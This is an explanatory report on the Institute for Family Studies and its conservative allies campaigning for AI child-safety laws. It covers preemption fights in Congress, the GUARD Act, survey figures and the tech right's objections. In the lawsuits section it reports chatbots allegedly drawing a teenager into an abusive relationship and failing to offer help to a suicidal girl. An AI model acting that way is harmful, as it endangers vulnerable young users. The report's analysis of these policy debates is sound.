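# The Institute for Family Studies and the conservative coalition for AI child-safety rules

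## The Institute for Family Studies and its allies

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a socially conservative think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that studies marriage, birth rates and child-rearing and argues for policies to strengthen the family. Since 2025 it has also been one of the main advocates on the American right for laws protecting children from AI products, especially chatbots. Its allies, who can be called the "family-first right", are a loose group of religious, pro-family and populist conservatives who judge technology policy first by its effect on children and families. Their main opponents are the tech right, a group within the same Republican coalition made up of investors and founders, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who are aligned with President Donald Trump and favor light regulation of AI.

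The two camps argue mostly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. When the argument began in the spring of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on AI. Most AI-specific rules were state rules, so preempting them without writing federal ones would have left few such rules. Some of those state laws dealt with AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or another human relationship. The family-first groups want more such laws, and they most often propose age verification, which requires a service to establish whether a user is an adult before giving access, for instance by checking an identity document.

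### From social media to AI

The sociologist Brad Wilcox founded IFS in 2009 and became its first president. It was called the Ridge Foundation until 2013, according to *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run site that tracks nonprofits. Its original concern was marriage. The institute's *Our Mission* describes the fact that about half of American children grow up outside an intact married home as a leading danger to the country. Carter Skeel is now executive director, and technology is one of the organization's four initiatives. The others deal with marriage, birth rates and the "success sequence", the idea that finishing school, working and marrying before having children keeps people out of poverty.

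Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, traces it to a 2019 meeting in Richmond, Virginia. In *Putting Family First in Technology*, an interview with Bullivant on IFS's site, he said that several dozen mothers there told him and Wilcox that the biggest threat to their families was their children's addiction to electronics. Toscano later stepped down as executive director to work on technology full time.

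The early work concerned pornography sites, app stores and social media. IFS drafted model laws, briefed state legislators and wrote to courts. Toscano says it contributed to several dozen state laws, while IFS's *Family First Technology Initiative* page credits the initiative's policy work with more than a dozen. Many groups worked on these laws, so any count depends on what qualifies as a contribution. The biggest win came in 2025, when the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. Wilcox, along with scholars including Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, had filed a brief supporting the law. Earlier rulings had treated age checks as too heavy a burden on adults' speech, and Toscano says many analysts had expected his side to lose.

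AI was a natural next issue because Toscano thought Congress was repeating an old mistake. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a law from the 1990s, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In Toscano's view, judges read it so broadly that social media companies were liable for almost nothing, and children were harmed as a result. He thought a ban on state AI laws would protect AI companies in the same way.

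By then he had already started working on the subject. He conducted one of the first national surveys on AI companions, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Michael Toscano* page, and co-wrote "A Future for the Family", a joint statement by several dozen conservatives in the religious magazine *First Things*. In May 2025 he and Wilcox also signed a National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety. According to InfluenceWatch, the signatories wanted bans on manipulative design, independent safety audits, and product liability for AI products that put minors at risk.

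### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's large tax and spending package. Section 43201 of the bill was a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters argued that having to obey a "patchwork" of differing state laws would slow American firms in their race with China. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill but wrote on June 3 that she would have voted no had she known the moratorium was in it (Poynter, 2025).

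The broad wording was a large part of what drew the family-first groups together. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, Daniel Cochrane (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, argued that this phrase could cover TikTok's feed or Instagram's recommendations. It could therefore end laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age verification for minors on social media. The text was untested, but if his reading was right, people who had spent years working on social media laws stood to lose those too.

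The newer laws were more clearly at risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* lists several: a Utah law against advertising to users of mental health chatbots, state laws requiring AI companions to disclose that they are not human, and bans on AI-generated pornographic deepfakes.

Senate Republicans changed the provision because they were moving the package through budget reconciliation. That procedure lets a simple majority pass a bill but confines it to budget matters, so they had to tie the moratorium to money. A state could still regulate AI on paper if it was willing to lose federal money. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) write in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that states would have to comply to get a share of $500 million for AI projects, and that the Commerce Department could also take back broadband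 money it had already promised to states that refused.

The conservative opposition had very little organization. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Brad Littlejohn, a writer on technology and Christian ethics, recalls a Signal group chat that included a good share of the "couple dozen" people then working on conservative AI policy. Heritage's staff published analyses of the bill. IFS signed letters, wrote editorials and commissioned a poll that found voters opposed by three to one. Toscano gives most of the credit in the Senate to two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who opposed the provision in public. On July 1, 2025, Blackburn offered an amendment to strike it, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

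Littlejohn claims the Signal group played a "non-trivial role" in this, and Toscano calls IFS a small part of a mass movement. Both descriptions seem fair, given who else had objected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and a letter from 140 civil society groups, along with civil rights organizations and trial lawyers. The governors probably influenced Republican senators more than any think tank did, but the conservative analysts could offer a reason, in conservative terms, to vote against part of their own president's bill.

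The vote also did not mean that these conservatives opposed preemption in principle. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, Blackburn (2025) defended the states' right to act *until* Congress passed preemptive laws. She named her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on platforms' duties to minors, as one of those laws.

### The defense bill and the Alliance for a Better Future

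Littlejohn's group stayed in touch over the summer and added members. In early September 2025 he convened a meeting of what he then called the Conservative AI Policy Coalition. The members settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection," meaning that Congress could override state AI laws only if it replaced them with strong federal protections for families, workers and communities. In the meantime, they would press for new state laws, including ones to keep minors off harmful AI companions. Littlejohn had been at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington think tank that applies religious moral teaching to public policy. In 2025 he moved to American Compass, which argues for a more worker-centered conservative economics.

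The second round came that autumn. On November 17, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, and Trump promoted preemption on social media the next day, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year and members are reluctant to vote against it. In late November, Bailey (2025) noted in *IFS Insights* that nobody had settled how long the new ban would last. In early December, the proposal failed to win enough support to be included in the bill. Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws, which moved the dispute out of Congress for a while.

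By this time Littlejohn had decided that a Signal group was not enough. He drew up plans for a permanent organization with Tim Estes, who runs the AI company AngelQ and campaigns for children's online safety. The Alliance for a Better Future launched on March 23, 2026, three days after the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. Estes is its chairman, and Janet Kelly, who was Virginia's secretary of health and human resources under Governor Glenn Youngkin, is its chief executive. Littlejohn kept his job at American Compass and chairs the Alliance's policy council.

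The agenda is wider than child safety. Littlejohn describes three parts, covering the family, workers and creators, and national security and self-government, the last of which would make AI firms answerable to American law and traditions of local rule. The publicity emphasizes children, though, and the launch video featured parents testifying to Congress about the harm chatbots had done to their children. The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, and Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that the money would go to federal and state lobbying and to advertising. That is a large sum for social conservatives working on technology, but small compared with the $100 million super PAC that Andreessen's firm has backed on the other side.

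The membership is harder to pin down than it should be. According to the Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), nine organizations have representatives on the policy council, but the announcement names only five:

- IFS, which brings research, polling and model laws.
- The Family Policy Alliance, which works with conservative family groups in state capitals.
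- The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign against pornography and sexual abuse with long experience of fighting technology companies.
- American Principles Project, an advocacy group that campaigns in elections on family issues and so can threaten politicians with a cost at the polls.
- The Heritage Foundation.

Heritage's membership is in dispute. Mitchell (2026) reported the launch for the Daily Signal in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, and an editor's note now corrects the story: "Heritage is not part of the Alliance." The note is undated and unexplained, but Heritage founded the Daily Signal and ran it for a decade, so the correction deserves more weight than the press release. A week after the launch, Macias (2026) still listed Heritage on the council in a Fox News story, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*. Mitchell's corrected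 story keeps the total at nine and names the other four groups.

Heritage's published positions do not show that it changed sides. In June 2025 Cochrane opposed the moratorium but invited Congress to place narrow limits on state laws modeled on those of California and Colorado, which he thought were hard on small developers. On December 12 his colleague Wesley Hodges (2025), in *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, rejected blanket preemption and supported real national standards. Four days later Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, explained that Heritage's technology staff wanted federal standards first and preemption of conflicting state laws after, which is close to Littlejohn's slogan. Heritage's own ideas about the details include Hodges's proposal, in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, to let an AI company charter its model under one state's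 law. Other states could not then impose conflicting rules on the matters the charter covers, and minimum federal protections would stop states from competing to have the laxest rules. The only change that can be dated is in Heritage's membership of the Alliance, in March 2026 or soon after.

### Allies outside the Alliance

The Ethics and Public Policy Center has long supplied the movement with people and legal ideas, though the Alliance has not named it as a member. Toscano's list of those who worked for age verification begins with Clare Morell, a fellow at the center, and also includes Littlejohn. The center and IFS were working together before the Alliance formed, and in 2022 they jointly published model policies for states on teenagers and social media.

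Hawley and Steve Bannon are weaker allies. The Alliance's launch announcement gives neither man a role, and their complaint is broader than IFS's, covering jobs and the power of a few very rich men as much as children. Hawley can write bills and hold up other people's, which no think tank can do. He wrote the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, puts him among the "Skeptics", one of three conservative camps on AI, and notes that he has made opposition to the technology a growing part of his political identity. Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, used his *War Room* podcast and its audience to oppose the moratorium.

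Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, is a more distant ally. She chairs Humans First, a group that has organized rallies against data centers, and Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* describes her working alongside progressive advocates of AI safety. IFS has also joined with groups it would agree with on little else. In March it signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) together with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America.

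### Who pays

IFS is small. Its revenue was about $288,000 in 2012 and about $1.37 million in 2023, according to the tax filings that InfluenceWatch collects. The Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, a conservative funder, gave it between $50,000 and $150,000 a year from 2013 to 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) page records a $550,000 grant for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", equal to about 40 percent of IFS's revenue in 2023. The donor, a nonprofit best known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity, also signed the March declaration. IFS had worked on children and technology since 2019, and the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page places the award in 2025. This timing is evidence against the suspicion that people worried about AI catastrophe simply bought conservative support. But the page gives no month,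 so the money could have arrived before or after the moratorium fight, and a grant of that size may well have enlarged IFS's work on AI even if it did not start it.

Less is public about the Alliance. Its launch announcement gives a spending target but names no donors. Littlejohn's account doesn't name any either, though he thanks American Compass for supporting his work on the project.

Public First Action, a separate organization from the Alliance, is trying to win over the same voters. In July 2026 it launched a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). It also has a disclosure problem. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the group for raising money through a type of nonprofit that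 can keep its donors' names private.

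## The case for child-safety rules

The groups in this coalition distrust AI companies for different reasons, but they make much the same argument about children and chatbots. They say AI companions exploit a child's need for other people, and parents can't keep up with these products alone, so the law has to help them. They also say the states must stay free to act until Congress passes a law that is just as strong.

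### The family-first argument

Toscano bases his argument on human nature. In comments to National Review, which Point of View reposted as *AI Threat to Children*, he objected to any product that "seeks to be humanlike" and presents itself as a better therapist, priest or friend than a person. He called such products "an attack on what it means to be human beings" and asked AI companies to "refrain from seeking to hijack our social natures."

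A better safety filter would not answer Toscano's objection, because a companion that never mentioned sex or suicide would still take a friend's place, which is what he objects to. Taken at face value, his objection applies to adults too, but IFS's allies in Congress have not tried to keep adults off AI companions. The case for restricting children's access is easier to make, since the law already keeps many products from them that adults may buy.

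The evidence for the claim about parents is mostly accounts of individual families. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) recounts a *60 Minutes* segment about a girl who told a chatbot on the app Character.AI 55 times that she was suicidal. Her parents say that the chatbot never gave her resources for getting help, and that they thought she was texting friends. The girl was Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that she began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

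In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, 38 percent of high school students agreed that talking to AI was easier than talking to their parents, according to the group's newsletter. Nearly a third of students who talked to AI for personal reasons did so on a device or software provided by their school, which parental controls on a child's own phone would miss.

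The fullest version of the argument about the states is in a letter to Trump dated December 5, 2025, which IFS published with that account of the *60 Minutes* case. Republican leaders had just dropped preemption from the defense bill, and within hours the signatories had learned that the White House was considering an executive order against state AI laws. They asked Trump not to sign it. In its introduction, IFS refers to several dozen groups, but the published list has 22. These include the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and two state family-policy groups, but also Common Sense Media, the lobbying arm of the American Psychological Association, and Encode AI, a left-leaning AI policy group.

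The signatories grant that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation, but they object to blocking those laws before strong federal ones pass. If that happens, they write, "there will be a gap in accountability and American children will suffer." They add that bereaved parents spent years winning basic protections from state legislatures while the federal government failed them, and that preemption would turn those parents' work into "a tool for industry to wield against them."

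This is the most persuasive part of the case because it holds even for someone who would prefer a single national rule. Eight states passed laws on chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and Congress had passed none on AI companions when the letter went out. It remains unclear how much a federal law would have to do before states gave up any authority. The letter calls for a federal standard that leaves states free to legislate on future threats. Nine days earlier, Toscano and Hayden (2025) had accepted in *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* that "narrow preemption" might be appropriate in a separate AI bill. A federal law could easily meet the article's standard without leaving states the freedom the letter calls for.

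### The lawsuits

The best-known case is Megan Garcia's. She sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, seven months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had hired them. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings did not disclose the terms.

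Suits against OpenAI have since multiplied. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general, mostly from conservative states, announced cases against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five more from private plaintiffs that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, says one of its new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom around the start of December, there to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The eight state suits are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations reaching the same result would be, because the states coordinated, hired the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages.

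A complaint is one side's account. If it reproduces genuine chat logs, it can show that a chatbot sent a child certain messages, and so that the safeguards failed at least once, but not that the messages caused a death. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, and his case ended without a trial, so no court decided what part the chatbot played. Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots harm children, because people don't sue over conversations that went well.

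The evidence needed depends on the rule. A few well-documented cases are enough to justify forbidding companies from offering children a chatbot that urges them to hurt themselves, even if legislators don't know how often this happens. Banning all minors from using any AI companion is a bigger step, and it requires either evidence that harm is common or agreement with Toscano that simulated friendship is in itself bad for children.

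### The 42 percent figure

To argue that the problem is common, the coalition and sympathetic reporters often cite a survey in which 42 percent of high schoolers said they or someone they know had used AI for companionship. The figure comes from *Hand in Hand*, a CDT report on AI in schools (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). CDT surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 online between June and August 2025, using quotas and weighting to match the national population.

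Forty-two percent of the students said that "they or a friend of theirs" had held back-and-forth conversations with AI "as a friend/companion" during the past school year. Forty-two percent also reported this for mental health support, and 42 percent for escaping from real life. Nineteen percent reported it for a romantic relationship.

The sample is decent, but the 42 percent figure counts students who said that they "or a friend" had used AI as a companion, so one heavy user can produce a yes from everybody who knows about it. Suppose each student answers for six people, themselves and five friends, whose habits are unrelated. If only 9 percent of students used AI as a companion, the chance that none of the six did would be 0.91 to the sixth power, or about 0.57, and about 43 percent of students would say yes. Real friends tend to share habits, and students don't know everything their friends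 do in private, so the true share is probably higher than 9 percent. If the students answered honestly, at most 42 percent of them used AI this way themselves, but the survey doesn't show how much lower the real figure is.

Asking teenagers only about themselves gives a smaller number. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, and 16 percent said they had used chatbots for casual conversation. This is closer to a direct measure of companionship, though casual conversation isn't quite companionship either. Many more had used chatbots to search for information (57 percent) or get help with schoolwork (54 percent).

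Neither survey supports Senator Chris Murphy's claim that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship." Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, made the claim at the launch of Hawley's bill on AI companions, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

Data on how many teenagers use chatbots also doesn't measure how many are harmed. CDT came closest to measuring harm from these conversations when it asked about personal chatbot use hurting students' studies, which about one in six said had happened to them or someone they knew. On present evidence, a sizable minority of American teenagers talk to chatbots socially and a small number of families report terrible outcomes, but it is unknown how often these conversations lead to such outcomes.

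### The GUARD Act

Hawley's GUARD Act is the coalition's most direct answer to AI companions. He introduced it on October 28, 2025, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as his main partner. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a substantially rewritten version 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2026) reproduces both texts.

| | October 2025 text | April 2026 text |
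|---|---|---|
| Who must check ages | Providers of any chatbot | Providers of AI companions only |
| What counts as an AI companion | A chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, by showing attachment, engaging with emotional disclosures or keeping up a persona |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
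| Sexual-content offense | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that risks soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual content or shows it to them |
| Self-harm and violence offense | Encouraging, promoting or coercing it, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The April version applies to anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers. It exempts tools that can't discuss anything outside a set purpose, such as a store's customer service bot.

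A company offering an AI companion would have to require every user to have an account. On the day the law took effect, it would have to freeze every existing account until the user proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could check a government ID or rely on age information already tied to a credit card, an app store account or a phone's operating system. It would have to repeat the checks periodically. It could keep the data only as long as necessary and could not sell or share it.

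If the check found that a user was under 18, the company would have to bar that user from its companions, even if a parent approved. The lack of a parental exception is a little surprising from a movement that emphasizes parental authority, and many of the state social media laws it defends rely on parental consent. But it fits Toscano's view that the product itself is the problem.

The disclosure rules apply to all chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. A chatbot could not claim to be human or a licensed professional, and it would have to remind users at regular intervals that it doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The two crimes also apply to all chatbots. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. The penalty would be a fine, with no prison term.

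Jared Hayden, an analyst on Toscano's team at IFS, thinks age verification makes the other child-safety rules enforceable. In the magazine Compact in May 2026, he pointed to a California law that protects users "known to be minors" and a New Hampshire law on chatbots that endanger children. Neither law specifies how a company would know a user's age, so a company can avoid liability by never finding out, which an age-verification requirement would prevent.

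Hayden's argument is sound for AI companions, but the committee's changes weakened it for other chatbots. The October text required every chatbot provider to check ages. The April text doesn't require this of companies that make general assistants, so a prosecutor would again have to show that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was dealing with children. This matters because the newest lawsuits are about ChatGPT. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on how courts would read the phrase about "emotional disclosures," and EFF, a digital rights group, finds the definition unclear in borderline cases. Medill News Service reported after the committee vote that all chatbots would have to verify ages, but only the October text required that.

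The U.S. attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on age checks, disclosure and minors' access. State attorneys general could seek court orders to stop violations. Parents would get no new right to sue, although Hawley has a separate bill that would allow product-liability suits over AI. The bill would not preempt state laws that protect users at least as much as it does, which is what the family-first groups want.

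### Support and progress

*Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists dozens of endorsements. Endorsers from the coalition include IFS, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, American Principles Project, and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying affiliate. The Family Research Council and the legislative arm of Concerned Women for America, two older Christian conservative groups, are also listed. Clare Morell, a fellow at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, signed as an individual, so the center itself is not an endorser. The Family Policy Alliance is not on the list.

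These endorsements date from 2025, so they were for the broader text. At least two of the groups also welcomed the narrower one. Hayden praised it in his article, and in *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026), American Principles Project urged the full Senate to pass it quickly.

Democrats make up 13 of the bill's 20 Senate sponsors named in the official print, U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). Although the vote was unanimous, Ted Cruz of Texas called for changes to the ban right after voting yes, and Alex Padilla of California raised privacy concerns about the age checks.

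The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11, 2026, and a House version appeared the same week as the committee vote. The Senate had not voted on the bill by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Hawley will have to reintroduce it. In June, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California introduced a competing bill on chatbots and children, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and "parental empowerment." Another Senate committee later advanced four child-safety measures, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

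### Where the allies differ

IFS and the Ethics and Public Policy Center approach AI as a family issue, asking how a product affects a child's friendships, sexual development and home life. Their preferred remedies, such as age checks and liability, come from their work on pornography and social media. Keeping minors off a company's AI companions would address much of their immediate complaint, but not Toscano's deeper objection to simulated human relationships.

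Child-safety rules alone would not satisfy Hawley. He has investigated Meta over its chatbot's messages to children and held a hearing with bereaved parents, but he also warned about jobs and human dignity in a 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference. Bannon shares his worries about jobs and concentrated wealth, which child-safety rules would do little to address.

Hawley has also taken up the dangers of advanced AI itself. A second bill he has with Blumenthal, S. 2938, would create a federal program in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their own products, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. Their reasons concerned cyberattacks and frontier AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,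 2026) quotes the letter, which cites "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites and concludes that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

IFS showed some concern about these questions when it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. But the broader bill is harder to pass than the GUARD Act because Republicans would have to accept that the technology may be dangerous to everyone. Trump rejected that idea the same week, calling talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting past the November election.

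## The case for light regulation and one national rule

Johnson's warning about smothering innovation echoes an argument David Sacks and Marc Andreessen have made since 2025. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, or "AI czar," until March 2026. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Both want Congress to pass one light set of national rules and keep states from adding heavier ones.

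### Startups, China and the national market

In November 2025 Andreessen wrote on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer" and that no issue mattered more to startups, which he calls "Little Tech," according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

The argument is that each state AI law imposes a fixed cost on companies. Someone at every company that might be affected has to read the law, decide whether it applies and perhaps change the product. That takes roughly as much work at a firm of ten people as at Google, which has a legal department to do it. The small firm has to take engineers off the product. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, by the investment firm a16z, concludes that state patchworks "have the power to cripple Little Tech." Startups already have this problem in employment and privacy law. *Digesting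 Trump's AI wishlist for Congress*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, says that differing state rules affect where young companies hire, how they grow and what they pay their lawyers.

This argument should appeal to people who distrust the biggest technology companies, since its premise is that those companies will cope with fifty rulebooks and their future competitors won't. But Google and OpenAI also lobbied for Trump's December order against state laws, Michigan Public reports. That weakens the argument a little, because they would have had less reason to do so if the patchwork mostly held back their smaller rivals.

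Sacks talks more about China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he imagined 1,200 state AI laws "clamping down on innovation" and said he worried that "we could lose the AI race," according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. (Michigan Public had reported that more than 100 had already passed.) He also cited Stanford research in which 83 percent of people surveyed in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. He fears that American pessimism will lead to rules that slow American labs and let China catch up.

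That chain is more plausible for some laws than for others. State rules on how companies train their largest models might slow those companies down, but it is much harder to see how barring 14-year-olds from a companion app would.

The third argument is that AI rules should be national. A company that trains a model in one state sells it in all of them, so a large state that regulates how models are built is in effect regulating for the whole country. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress published on March 20, 2026, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The argument also has a partisan version for conservatives. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House Is Wrong*, the White House defended the December order as protection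 from the "woke" rules of Democratic states.

### The coalition's reply on China

Brad Littlejohn and Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, answered the China argument soon after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. In the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, they argue that a country whose children depend on chatbots for company will raise adults who can't concentrate, communicate or think critically, and that it won't lead the world in anything.

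Littlejohn and Hiner also argue on economic grounds that top AI researchers are scarce and that companies assign them to whatever makes money fastest. They point to Meta, which spent $14.3 billion to bring in much of the team at the data company Scale AI and, they say, used its talent to build more engaging chatbots for the young. If the law closed off that market, they argue, companies would put more effort into industrial, military and scientific AI, and into educational products that are good for children.

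It is a reasonable guess about incentives, but they give no example of an age limit that led to better technology. A company barred from selling to teenagers might sell more AI companions to adults instead. Their argument is stronger against the claim that child-safety rules would make America lose the AI race, because the GUARD Act doesn't restrict industrial or military uses of AI.

### What the tech right offers on children

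Andreessen's firm, a16z, does propose some protections. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which it sent to Congress in late 2025, would keep children under 13 off AI services unless a parent consents. For users aged 13 to 17, companies would have to let parents set privacy and content controls, limit hours of use and see basic information about how their child uses the product. Companies would also have to tell minors that the chatbot is not a person, a licensed professional or a crisis service, and have procedures for users who talk about suicide, including referral to prevention services. The firm opposes any "blanket prohibition" on minors using AI.

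The protections for teenagers apply only "when providers know users are minors," and a company that never checks ages may not know which users are minors. Jared Hayden of IFS found the same weakness in California's law.

The roadmap would leave the states a fair amount of authority. Congress would take the lead on how companies develop models, while states could still punish harmful uses, including in children's safety and mental health, and their courts could still hear injury claims. The line between development and use is clear enough when a criminal uses a chatbot to commit fraud, but it is blurry for AI companions, because the alleged harm comes from how the company designed the product. A state law against chatbots that feign affection for children could count as regulating either development or use.

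### The White House framework

The March framework opens with children. The administration asks Congress to:

- give parents tools to manage their children's privacy, screen time, accounts and the content they see;
- require "commercially reasonable" age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, with a parent's word about the child's age as one acceptable method;
- require those services to have features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm;
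- confirm that existing privacy protections for children cover AI, including limits on using their data for training and targeted advertising.

It also warns Congress against vague content standards and "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," but states could keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material.

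Sacks defended the approach at a conference in Washington that month. "Our North Star on that issue has been parental empowerment," he said, and he called the complaint that this asks too much of parents "nonsensical," according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House and Republican Lawmakers Are Still at Odds on AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* makes the more practical argument that age verification is among the hardest things to run state by state, so a national system could make it easier to comply with and enforce.

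*White House AI Framework Requires Measures to Protect Kids* (2026), a Daily Signal story copied on QOSHE, reports the coalition's objections. Child-safety advocates worried most about the phrase "generally applicable." A law on AI companions applies to one technology, so it might not count as generally applicable, and Congress could then preempt the laws that the family-first groups had worked for. The framework's section on preemption protects general laws "including particular laws to protect children," which someone drafting a bill could read either way.

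The advocates also doubted that parental controls work. Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center had told Congress that the controls give parents "extremely limited" protection and oversight. Internal research at Meta found that parental supervision made little difference to children's use of social media, and according to an internal TikTok document, families don't use the controls. Those findings concern social media, but chatbot controls would depend on the same busy parents. Advocates also wanted limits on addictive design, which the framework doesn't mention. The framework's warning about liability also conflicts with the movement's view that lawsuits by bereaved families are one of its best tools.

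Janet Kelly, chief executive of the Alliance for a Better Future, was more receptive to the framework than some others in the coalition. In an interview with The Daily Signal, she called it "an excellent start" and welcomed its support for age verification, though she wanted Congress to go further.

### Free-market objections to the GUARD Act

Several libertarian and free-market groups have reasons to oppose the GUARD Act that don't depend on competition with China. *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids' AI Use* (Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that parents could not consent to a child's use of a banned chatbot, even if the child had autism and might benefit. Adults would also have to prove their age, often with a government ID, and so give up their anonymity. Companies can also lose the data. In October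 2025, a breach at the firm that checked ages for the chat platform Discord exposed the IDs of 70,000 users.

Cato published this on April 29, 2026. The next day, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version of the bill, which made part of Cato's argument out of date. Huddleston and Londoño warned that minors would lose access to homework helpers and customer service bots. The approved text doesn't cover most such tools, though it is unclear whether it covers general assistants. The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* also addresses the older, broader definitions.

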